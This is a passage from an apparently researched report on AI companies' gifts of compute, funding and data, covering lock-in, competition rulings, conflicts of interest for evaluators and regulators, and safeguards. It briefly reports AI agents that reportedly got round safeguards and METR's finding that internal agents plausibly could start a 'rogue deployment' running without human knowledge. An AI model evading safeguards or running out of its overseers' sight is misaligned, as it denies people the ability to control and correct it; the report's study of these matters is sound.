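4. The enclave's hardware signed a record of the software it was running, and an outside service checked the signature. This step, called attestation, assures both sides that nobody has swapped the approved code for something else.
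5. The model and the questions travelled to the enclave in encrypted form. The test ran, the results went to the researcher, and the enclave shut down and erased what was left.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test, with everyone already on the same call. Approval would probably take longer for real secrets, because lawyers and security staff would want to check the terms.

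The demonstration used stand-ins for both secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, instead of Claude, and the institute used five rows from a public set of biology questions. The researcher could also see the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warned that larger tests might leak information through the timing of signals between GPUs.

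In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test that used real confidential information. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) expects the method to be most useful for sensitive tests, such as tests on cyberattacks or tests run by government bodies. It would let a government use classified questions without showing them to the company.

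The test ran on Google's own cloud service, so testers had to trust the attestation rather than Google's good behaviour. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models, and a large one would need many GPUs working together, a setup in which Trask and colleagues expected leaks. Secrecy also keeps Google from seeing the failures it would need to fix, so the tester has to decide afterwards which questions and answers to reveal. An enclave doesn't help assessors who want to read a company's logs or talk to its engineers.

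### The cryptography disclosure

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say they promptly told the US government before going public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). The government had made its own announcement on 2 December. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

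Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained in detail how to attack a proposed digital signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so cryptographers could learn from the details without putting anyone at risk.

Secrecy is easier to justify in December's case than for most jailbreaks. A company usually has to know how a jailbreak works to block it, whereas an organisation can escape these weaknesses just by switching to the newer public "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The full method would therefore help attackers a great deal but be of very little use to most defenders.

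Outsiders have to take a lot on trust, including the claim that there is no immediate threat to the public. The companies have brought their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is some evidence of how seriously they take the problem. But partial information can also cause alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets before the joint statement appeared.

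The only government the statement mentions is that of the United States, although banks and ministries all over the world may use the same cryptography. They can start replacing it now, but they can't tell which systems to replace first without knowing which algorithms are weak.

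## Why companies give and why they hold back

AI companies usually give for several reasons, and a gift that serves the company can still be worth having. The reasons matter to recipients mainly because they affect how long the help will last. A company that gives credits to win customers will probably continue as long as the recipients seem likely to pay later. A gift meant to please a government may end when the government changes, as the 2024 Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI seems to have done.

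### Future customers

The commercial motive is the best documented because companies state it openly. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company runs its discounts for non-profits and scientific institutions inside the business because they have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value".

Anthropic is giving 10,000 scientists free use of Claude to start with. A lead researcher can then add the rest of the team to free standard seats, or to premium seats for $15 a month, for up to a year. After that, a team that has built its work around Claude will have to decide whether to start paying.

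Another Anthropic programme, Claude Corps, pays fellows to work at non-profits. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get a $10,000 grant and free credits. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said she hoped the idea would "take root" and that others, public or private, would build on it. She may well be sincere, but the programme will also teach the host organisations to work with Claude.

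The United Nations also appeals to this motive, predicting in its 2025 financing plan that neglected regions "will become new markets for innovation, services and growth" once they have the infrastructure. But a company looking for future customers will prefer a start-up in Nairobi to a ministry with no software budget, so the poorest countries benefit least from this motive.

### How lock-in works

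Customers may also stay because leaving is expensive. Suppose a laboratory accepts a one-year cloud credit. Computing is free that year, so the staff have little reason to compare prices. They store their data with the provider and use its database, login system and monitoring tools, which save time but work differently from other companies' versions. By the end of the year, they know the provider's system well and have 100 terabytes of data stored there.

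When the credit runs out, the laboratory can pay the issuer to stay or move its work elsewhere. Cloud companies have traditionally charged an egress fee for taking data out. At an illustrative 8 cents a gigabyte, moving 100,000 gigabytes would cost $8,000. The laboratory would also have to adapt its software to the new system, which would add $60,000 if it took two engineers three months at $10,000 a month each.

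Moving therefore costs $68,000. If the project has two years left, the issuer can charge up to $34,000 a year more than a competitor before leaving saves money. Ending the egress fee would lower that only to $30,000 a year, because most of the cost is the engineers' time.

API credits usually create less lock-in. A tester who sends the same questions to several companies' models can often switch between them by changing a few lines of code. The main exception is a customer who has adapted one company's model.

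### What competition authorities have found

France's competition authority has paid the most attention to credits. In its opinion on the cloud sector, the Autorité de la concurrence (2023) named cloud credits and egress fees as sector-wide risks to competition. It presented these risks as scenarios, not as findings that any company had broken the law. The market was already concentrated. The Autorité put Amazon's share of French revenue from cloud infrastructure and development platforms at 46 percent in 2021, and Microsoft's at 17 percent. A small cloud company can't easily match free credits from competitors of that size.

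The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of Britain's cloud market in July 2025. AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market, which was worth £10.5 billion in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the investigation found that both companies had significant market power, and that egress fees and technical barriers made it harder for customers to switch or to use two clouds at once. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its software than it charged customers of its own cloud. Free credits were not among the three areas in which the investigation recommended action.

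Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, adds that the CMA found that training staff on one company's system makes it costly to switch. OVHcloud, a smaller cloud company, told the CMA that technical differences were "the most important obstacle" to switching. OVHcloud competes with the companies it was complaining about, but the example above is consistent with its claim.

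The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has reached fewer conclusions. Under the Biden administration it opened an investigation into Microsoft's licensing, including whether tying office software to the cloud locks customers in, but doesn't seem to have published any findings. A separate FTC staff report in January 2025 examined the big cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned that such partnerships could make it more expensive for the AI developers to change clouds. A company that gives away API credits can therefore be locked in to a cloud supplier itself.

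### Remedies by the end of 2026

A 2023 French draft law would have stopped cloud companies from granting credits that last more than a year, according to LexBlog. The law that followed in May 2024 covers credits, egress fees and lock-in, according to Cloud Temple, a French cloud company. A time limit makes sense for ordinary business customers, because a long credit keeps them away from competitors. But the limit could hurt research teams that are slow to start, so lawmakers should treat research grants differently or count the year from first use.

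Britain accepted voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft. In March 2026, the two companies agreed to drop egress fees, for a switching period of at least 180 days, for UK customers who decide to move at least one service to another cloud. They also agreed to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds at once. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both had removed the switching fees and connected their data centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's.

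The CMA still wants customers to be able to manage logins across clouds and move their systems more easily. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records a call for evidence in November on login systems and on Kubernetes, software that many developers use to run applications on different clouds. The CMA has also proposed placing Microsoft's business software under its strictest digital rules and expects to decide by February 2027.

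The Balanced Economy, a non-profit that Kirkwood quotes, objects that voluntary commitments tend to be "overly general and difficult to enforce". That is a fair criticism of a promise to improve compatibility, but anyone can check whether a company still charges an egress fee. The European Union's Data Act will ban switching fees from 2027. The Stack reports that Microsoft says it has already abolished them worldwide for customers who change clouds, so a ministry in Nairobi may benefit too.

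In the example, however, removing the fee cuts the cost of leaving by only 12 percent. A donor that wanted recipients to be free to leave could also pay for some of the engineers' time, or help recipients build on software that runs on any cloud.

### Standards and tax

Companies can also gain a say in how others build and test AI. The evidence for this motive is indirect, since no company announces a gift as a way to influence a standard. Anthropic has given research laboratories and manufacturers access to a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices. The standard could save laboratories and manufacturers work and make the devices safer. If it spreads, Anthropic will also have a head start over other suppliers, which will have to follow rules it wrote.

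A regulator whose staff learned to judge models with one company's safety tests might later write those tests into its rules. Britain's AI Security Institute reduced this risk by developing its own testing software, Inspect AI.

Tax is a fairly weak motive for donating services, at least in the United States, because federal rules allow no charitable deduction for them. A company can deduct the ordinary costs of providing the services, such as electricity and salaries, but it could also deduct them if it sold the services.

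The $1 million credit described earlier cost the company $180,000 when its machines would otherwise have been idle. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, deducting that cost saves $37,800 in tax. If the company could deduct the credit's full face value, it would save $210,000 and make a $30,000 profit by giving away computing it could not have sold.

Donated hardware can get better tax treatment. A manufacturer that gives new equipment to an American university for research in the physical or biological sciences can sometimes deduct up to twice what the equipment cost to make. This gives a chipmaker some reason to donate GPUs to scientists, but not to a foreign regulator. A company making a loss has no taxable profit for the deduction to reduce.

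### Rivalry between the United States and China

Governments talk about this motive more than companies do. In 2024 the United States led a UN resolution on safe AI with more than 120 co-sponsors, and China followed with one, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, as a continuation of that effort. The organisation emphasises technology transfer and development over safety and rights, and most of its signatories are low- and middle-income countries.

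Either country could make a large difference cheaply. Mills cites Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, as saying that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, renting another 1,000 for a year would cost about $26 million.

So far the rivalry seems to have produced more sales than gifts. The US government is helping its companies export AI, and signatures on a Chinese agreement don't show how much technology China will hand over. The most useful result for poorer countries may be cheap Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, although the developers may not have released them to win influence.

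### Concern for safety

Companies also say they give because they worry about the harm AI could do, and the terms of some gifts support that claim. The AI Safety Fund's grants, for example, can pay for tests of any company's models, whereas a company that wanted only customers would have given credits for its own products. Anthropic also has no veto over what METR's embedded staff publish.

These gifts also improve a company's reputation, so they don't prove what its leaders believe. Fortune reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which is better evidence of generosity than of concern about safety. Even a selfish company has some reason to help its competitors avoid a disaster, because one caused by a single company's model could bring strict rules for all of them.

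### The promises of autumn 2026

Companies probably made the largest recent promises mainly to win goodwill with governments and the public. On 18 October, Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. Daily Baltic's *AI giants promise billions in future public benefits* (2026) puts the paper value at about $48 billion. Elon Musk then promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). On 5 November, OpenAI published a National Community Compact, a set of commitments to the places where it builds data centres.

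The companies give public-spirited reasons. Anthropic writes that AI may create enormous wealth but also instability for many workers, and that the pace of progress may require bolder responses. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* argues that more computing power will make AI cheaper and available to more people, and that the communities hosting the infrastructure should have a clear say.

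The timing suggests other reasons too. Rao (2026) points out in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while opinion was turning against AI. OpenAI's compact came two days after the midterm elections. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* that the company says it was working on the pledges before Americans voted strongly against the data centre boom. That is easy to believe, because a company can't put together such a programme in two days. But opposition to data centres was visible long before the vote, so OpenAI may still have wanted to calm it.

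According to Daily Baltic's summary, the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port says companies tie their promises to their own growth and to large building projects. Communities can often decide whether a company may build a data centre on municipal land. A promise that helps to win their approval is partly given in exchange for it, so a town should compare the promise with the land, electricity and quiet it would give up. Port thinks it is too early to make that comparison for the promises as a whole.

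Under Anthropic's promise, its board can add 2 percent of the company's shares to the fund for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. If the value doubles, the fund's stake could rise to 9 percent, or to 7 percent if each increase is measured from the previous one. The public would gain a great deal if Anthropic did well, but the fund would lose half its value if the share price halved.

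The fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns, not a charitable foundation. American foundations have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. On $48 billion that would be $2.4 billion, as much as the technology companies' entire pledge to the Genesis Mission. An LLC has no such minimum and has to disclose less. Anthropic says it chose this form to combine different kinds of giving, including direct payments to people.

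That choice also suggests that tax was not Anthropic's main concern. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains that the company can claim a deduction only when it moves shares to a public charity. It could have done that at once, so control seems to have mattered more. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused the company of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, called the announcement more "an intention to do things in the future" than an act.

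Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving but hasn't said whether any of the money will support AI governance. OpenAI's promise to report on its data centres' impact is smaller but closer to an in-kind contribution, because a council could use the reports when it considers the next application.

### Why companies withhold safety data

A company that gives away computing loses revenue when a paying customer wants the same machines. Sharing safety data has no such cost, since the company keeps its own copy, yet companies publish little of it in a form that others can compare. A simple model shows why.

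Suppose five companies each hold safety data worth 3 to each of the other four. A company that publishes its data loses 5 through staff time, bad publicity and legal risk. If all five publish, each receives data worth 4 × 3 = 12 and loses 5, for a net gain of 7. But a company that withholds its data while the other four publish gains 12.

| Other companies that share | Gain from sharing | Gain from withholding if the data is public | Gain from staying out of a closed pool |
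|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 0 |

When the data is public, a company always does better by 5 if it withholds, because its own disclosure doesn't change what it receives. So none of the five publishes, and each ends up with 0 instead of 7.

The companies can escape this by letting only contributors see the data. If the other four contribute, the fifth gains 7 by joining and nothing by staying out, so all five will continue to share. But sharing nothing is also stable, because a company that contributed alone would lose 5 and see no one else's data. Two contributors would still lose 2 each, but three would gain 1 each and the other two would then want to join, so an agreement among three companies is enough to start the pool.

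Outsiders get nothing from the closed pool. If each company's data were also worth 10 to regulators, researchers and customers, publishing everything would be worth 85 in total (35 to the companies and 50 to everyone else), compared with 35 for the closed pool.

### Attack warnings and bad test results

How much a company loses or gains by sharing depends on the kind of information. A company loses little by sending a confidential warning about a jailbreak, because customers don't see it, but the warning can be worth 3 to each recipient. If the sender loses 1 instead of 5, two companies are enough to start a pool, and each has a net gain of 2.

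Sharing an unflattering test result, by contrast, could cost a company 15 if customers might leave because of it. Even a pool with all five companies would then leave each of them worse off by 3. A closed pool would reduce this cost by keeping the result from customers. But customers and regulators need the result most, and competitors may learn little from another company's poor score.

The record mostly fits this explanation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks, but very few results in the Every Eval Ever database list a company research team as their source. Carmakers did pool unflattering results, but only the group averages became public.

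AI companies publish many failures in their system cards, although the model predicts that they would keep quiet. The model leaves out the benefits that a company gets from its own openness, such as trust from customers and governments. Each company also chooses its own tests and layout, which makes a bad result harder to compare with a competitor's and so less damaging to publish. Companies may not intend this effect, since writing a document in one's own format is also easier.

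The Forum doesn't fully match the model's closed pool either. Access depends on membership, so a member could receive warnings without sending any, although the others would probably notice because there are only six members.

Legal risk can also hold back sharing that would benefit every member, as competition law seems to have done with ways to detect distillation.

Governments could change these incentives as customers. If an agency preferred suppliers that publish complete test records, a company would gain from publishing whether or not its competitors did. In the example, the preference would have to be worth more than 5 to each company, which is plausible for a large government contract but not for a contract with one small ministry.

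## Conflicts of interest and the rules that limit them

A conflict of interest arises when someone who should judge or report on something fairly also stands to gain from a particular answer. The judgment may still be honest, but outsiders have less reason to trust it. Contributions from AI companies can create four such conflicts:

- A company supplies the evaluator that tests its models.
- A company supplies the government that regulates it.
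- A donor influences which questions researchers study.
- A company chooses which of its safety data other people see.

### Supplying the evaluator

OpenAI had a conflict of interest in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that it commissioned from Epoch AI and that tests its own models. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. They point out that, because of selection effects, such access can spoil a benchmark even if the company never trains a model on the questions.

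Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each of which would average 50 percent on a test with 300 questions. Luck typically moves a score by about 3 points, so the best of the ten will probably get about 54 percent. If the company releases that version and publishes its score, the score will be about 4 points too high, even if the company trained none of the versions on the answers.

METR could afford to replace the free tokens it gets from AI companies, since even fifty of the earlier $62,000 agent tests would cost only $3.1 million a year. But it can't buy access to unreleased models, and a company that disliked its conclusions could stop granting that access. The risk of losing it gives METR a stronger reason to be gentle with companies than the free tokens do.

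METR says that if it can't remove a conflict, it will disclose it in the affected assessment. Future jobs may be harder for rules to cover than gifts. Barnes wrote that METR competes with the leading AI companies for staff, so some of its evaluators could later want to work for a company they have tested.

### Supplying the regulator

On the morning of 8 October 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so, as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. Later that day in Washington, technology companies made their pledge to the Genesis Mission. Constantin pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were named in both the ICO's announcement and the government's list of donors.

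Nothing suggests that this was more than a coincidence. The gift goes to American science, and the ICO gets none of it. The ICO had also been examining the developers for two years. Seven of the ten developers on its list, including Apple and DeepSeek, weren't among the five donors Constantin named, and the two largest donors, Nvidia and AMD, weren't on the list. The ICO also didn't declare the matter closed. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, explains that the ICO will check whether the companies keep their promises. It has also contacted several developers about AI agents that reportedly got round safeguards.

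Large AI companies are in the news so often that their gift announcements will inevitably sometimes fall on the same day as a regulator's mention of them. If a company announces a gift on 30 days a year and some regulator mentions the company on 40, the two would coincide by chance about three times a year (30 × 40 / 365).

Hours before the summit, where Microsoft's chief executive was a guest of honour, the US administration suspended Microsoft from a programme that lets employers sponsor foreign staff for permanent residency. It also suspended Adobe and six IT services firms, and gave alleged fraud as the reason. A suspicious reader might still conclude that the administration punishes companies that don't give, because Microsoft wasn't one of the five named donors.

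The pledge raises a more serious question within the US government, which will receive help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while its own testing centre, CAISI, evaluates their models. It helps that the two roles belong to separate departments, since the Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. To show that the gift influenced officials, someone would need documents linking it to a decision, or a comparison of how officials treated donors and similar non-donors before and after the pledge. CAISI seems to publish too little about American models for an outsider to make that comparison.

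Britain has a similar overlap on a smaller scale. The AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's models and also runs the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helps to fund. The institute isn't a regulator, and the money goes to outside researchers, but a harsh assessment could still lead OpenAI to stop funding the project.

### The CCIA submissions

Companies often lobby the same public bodies they offer to help. In March 2026, for example, the trade association CCIA asked the UN's Global Dialogue to stay out of intellectual property and competition policy. Rules in those areas could be expensive for AI companies, which may have to pay for training data or make it easier for customers to leave.

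In March, CCIA wanted the Dialogue to leave copyright alone, but a month later it used the Dialogue to argue about copyright. In its written submission in April, CCIA didn't repeat the March request and called compulsory payment for training on publicly available data "economically distortive" and "administratively unworkable". It also opposed binding outcomes from the Dialogue and laws that force companies to disclose source code. The two texts don't necessarily conflict, because in April CCIA was answering a question about obstacles its sector faces.

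The April submission also describes the industry's voluntary help, such as wider access to AI tools and support for more languages. It asks the Dialogue to ensure that rules don't hold back adoption in countries at an early stage. A government can accept the help and ignore the advice, though that may be awkward when both come from the same companies.

None of this shows that CCIA changed the agenda. The General Assembly had already given the Dialogue seven themes, which did not include competition or intellectual property. If the Dialogue avoids both subjects, it may be following its mandate. CCIA also argued its case openly, in a public consultation.

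### Influence over what researchers study

In March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding tool Codex. The gift is worth an estimated $120,000, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. Trainees may find it easier to work on questions that the free tools can help answer, though the gift doesn't oblige anyone to study a particular topic.

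A donor can bias a field's research without corrupting any researcher. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies support researchers whose interests already suit them and don't interfere with their work. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, half on how people misuse AI models and half on flaws in the models themselves. A company gives compute credits to 25 of the misuse researchers, which doubles their output. The field now produces 75 papers on misuse and 50 on flaws, so misuse looks like the bigger problem even though every paper is honest.

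Some of the best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from research on social media, where companies also control most of the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It used public records to identify authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or published with their employees. For 49 percent of the papers, at least one author had a tie recent enough that the journal's rules would require disclosure. Only 20 percent of all 295 papers mentioned any tie. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one.

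A small group of researchers received most of the support. Only 21 percent of the authors had a tie, and the top tenth accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration. Academic editors, who help decide what the journals publish, had ties more often than authors (34 percent).

Company ties were also unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation and rare in papers on how the platforms work. A company might well prefer that researchers look for the problem in its users rather than its product. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether company support changed what researchers studied or went to researchers who were already studying those topics.

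Their definition of a tie is broad enough to include one joint paper with a Google employee, even if the author's next paper is about Facebook. But public records miss many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They also disclose that two of them belong to a research centre that has received funding and cloud credits from Microsoft.

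*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded 49,811 AI papers from ten leading conferences. Companies funded about 10 percent of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51 percent. About 12 percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funders and 2 percent of those with none. Companies may choose strong researchers, so the difference is evidence that company-funded papers get more attention, not that they are biased. The data also leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and may miss donated credits that authors didn't acknowledge.

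*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counted authors instead of funders and found a higher figure. About 28 percent of papers on language processing had at least one author from industry, rising to more than a third in 2024. Readers can at least see an author's employer on the first page. The share may be higher in research on AI's effects on society. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study in which 59 percent of papers on ethical and social questions had an author with financial ties to a large technology company.

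These figures show how common the ties are, but not whether company money makes conclusions about AI kinder to the companies.

### Choosing which data to release

A company that studies its own products can publish the flattering results and withhold the rest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) report that four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including those who used its virtual-reality devices. The employees also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

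Selective publication is harder to detect when everything the company publishes is true. Facebook employees once reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. But hate speech had just peaked on every platform and was falling anyway, so the bans may have done little. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, although some of the company's measures presumably have.

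The choice of statistical standard can also favour a company. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. In a joint study of the 2020 US election, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value was 0.076, which the researchers treated as not significant, although it would have met the threshold used for well-being. Such corrections are good practice, so the better criticism is that the test for benefits was too easy to pass.

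AI companies have sometimes allowed unflattering conclusions to be published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models in early 2026. METR needed their approval to disclose non-public evidence, but the companies had no editorial control. METR's main finding, summarised in *Progress Report March* (2026), was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Readers can't see the evidence the companies held back, so they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

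### What medicine has found

Medical researchers have tested whether a study's funder affects its result. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

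Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, so if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show whether the two groups differed. Sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality and were better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is receiving which treatment, so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the bias.

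More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that antidepressants and antipsychotics appeared 49 percent more effective when their own makers sponsored the trial. To test whether companies just sponsor trials of better drugs, the paper compared trials of the same drugs under different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a competitor's drug, Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials that had other funding.

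Most of this gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained little of it. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

Publication bias is the finding most likely to carry over to AI, because a company can withhold a bad test result just as a drug maker can leave a trial unpublished. Suppose a company commissions 20 honestly conducted tests, and half produce reassuring results. If it publishes all 10 reassuring results but only 4 of the others, 71 percent of the published results are reassuring.

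The size of the sponsorship effect in medicine is a poor guide to its size in AI testing. Drug trials measure agreed outcomes, whereas AI testers can choose the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, which leaves more room for bias. But a researcher with free API credits usually designs the study without the company, so the credits may bias the results less than a drug maker's sponsorship does. The direction of the bias is also uncertain. A drug maker wants its drug to look safe, while an AI company may benefit from a finding that its model is dangerous, because such a finding also draws attention to the model's capabilities.

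### Whether industry-led audits are credible

Manheim and colleagues argue that audits led by AI companies lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They compare the companies to a business that refuses an outside audit because it has already checked its own books, or that writes its own accounting standards. They also object to audits that help a company fix faults quietly before release, because the public never learns that the company built an unsafe system. They prefer an independent standards board in which companies take part but don't control the outcome.

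Participants at a February 2026 meeting were concerned that if a few companies dominate the debate about which risks are acceptable and how to deal with them, the societies that bear the consequences will have little say (Tewari and Hickok, 2026, *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*).

METR's early work supports part of the critique. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements that gave METR no right to disclose its findings. METR asked people not to call the tests audits.

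Supporters of these contributions reply that much of the testing wouldn't happen without the companies' help. METR needed access to internal models from four competing companies for its 2026 risk report, and no foundation could have bought that access. Barnes adds that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models.

This reply is convincing for access but not for money, since foundations already pay for METR's staff and for much of Epoch AI's work. Manheim and colleagues don't oppose access either. They think auditors may do better work inside a company, even under confidentiality agreements, as long as the agreements are public and readers know what the auditor can't say. An auditor negotiating alone can hardly insist on this disclosure, because the company can refuse to let it in, but a standards board could ask every company for it.

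### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | Conflict it mainly limits | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funds with blind allocation | Influence over research; supplying the evaluator | Pooled funds support METR, but it isn't clear whether any AI fund allocates blindly |
| Several donors | Supplying the evaluator; influence over research | METR |
| No company veto over publication | Choosing which data to release; supplying the evaluator | METR's 2026 risk report and its work inside Anthropic |
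| Multi-year grants that the donor can't withdraw | Supplying the evaluator; influence over research | Unclear |
| Public registers of gifts | All four, by making them visible | MATS and Epoch AI |
| Rules on gifts to government | Supplying the regulator | General rules exist, such as the World Health Organization's checks on company gifts |
| Credits usable with any supplier | Influence over research; supplying the evaluator | Cash grants for computing do the same job |

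In a pooled fund, donors pay into one pot and a panel chooses the recipients. Allocation is blind if the donors don't know who has applied and the applicants don't know whose money they would get. Compute credits make this difficult, because recipients have to log in to the donor's service, where the donor can see who they are. The fund could take cash instead, or hold the accounts itself and run the researchers' jobs for them. The fund's manager also matters. The AI Safety Fund gives less protection against conflicts of interest now that the Frontier Model Forum runs it than it did under an independent manager. Where companies sit on the board, caps on donors' votes can help.

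An evaluator with five equal donors loses a fifth of its income if it offends one and that donor withdraws. But five AI companies might all dislike the same finding, so the donors should also have different interests, as METR's do. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a foundation, in October 2026, which makes it less dependent on AI companies but more dependent on one donor.

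Oostrom's results suggest that a ban on vetoes is among the most valuable safeguards, because most of the bias arose at publication. However, the ban covers only tests that outsiders run, so a company can still withhold the results of its own. If companies had to register each test publicly before starting it, as drug researchers do, outsiders would notice when a result wasn't published. For dangerous tests, the entry could give only a general category.

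Long grants reduce an evaluator's fear of losing support, especially if they are paid in advance. Suppose a company gives an evaluator $1 million a year for three years. If the company can cancel at any time, a critical report at the end of the first year puts $2 million at risk. If the company has paid everything in advance, the report puts no funding at risk until the grant is due for renewal. If the grant is in credits, the company would also have to promise not to suspend the account or exclude services the evaluator needs.

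A register lets readers take a conflict of interest into account, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Epoch AI lists only donations of $70,000 or more, a threshold that would omit nearly all gifts of credits to individual researchers. Companies should keep registers too, because they know who received their credits. In the social media research, journals relied on authors to declare their ties, and more than half of the papers with ties mentioned none.

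US federal agencies generally need authority from Congress to accept gifts. For AI, a sensible rule would stop an agency from taking compute credits or staff from a company it tests or regulates, and let a separate science agency distribute such help. The rule would need an exception for access to models, since government testers can't do their job without it.

If researchers can spend a credit with any supplier, the donor has less influence over whose models they study. Cash grants for computing, such as those from the AI Safety Fund and Coefficient Giving, already allow this. Companies have a reason to prefer credits for their own services, because a credit spent with a competitor costs them cash.

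## Voluntary gifts compared with levies and legal duties

A government that wants a dependable supply of money or safety data can charge companies a levy (a compulsory payment set aside for a stated purpose) or pass a law that makes them disclose the data. Rules on conflicts of interest can't make a company give anything. Levies and disclosure laws are slow and provoke opposition, so they are worth the trouble only if voluntary promises fall short. On the most detailed count so far, companies could show that they had done about half of what they promised.

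### The 2023 White House commitments

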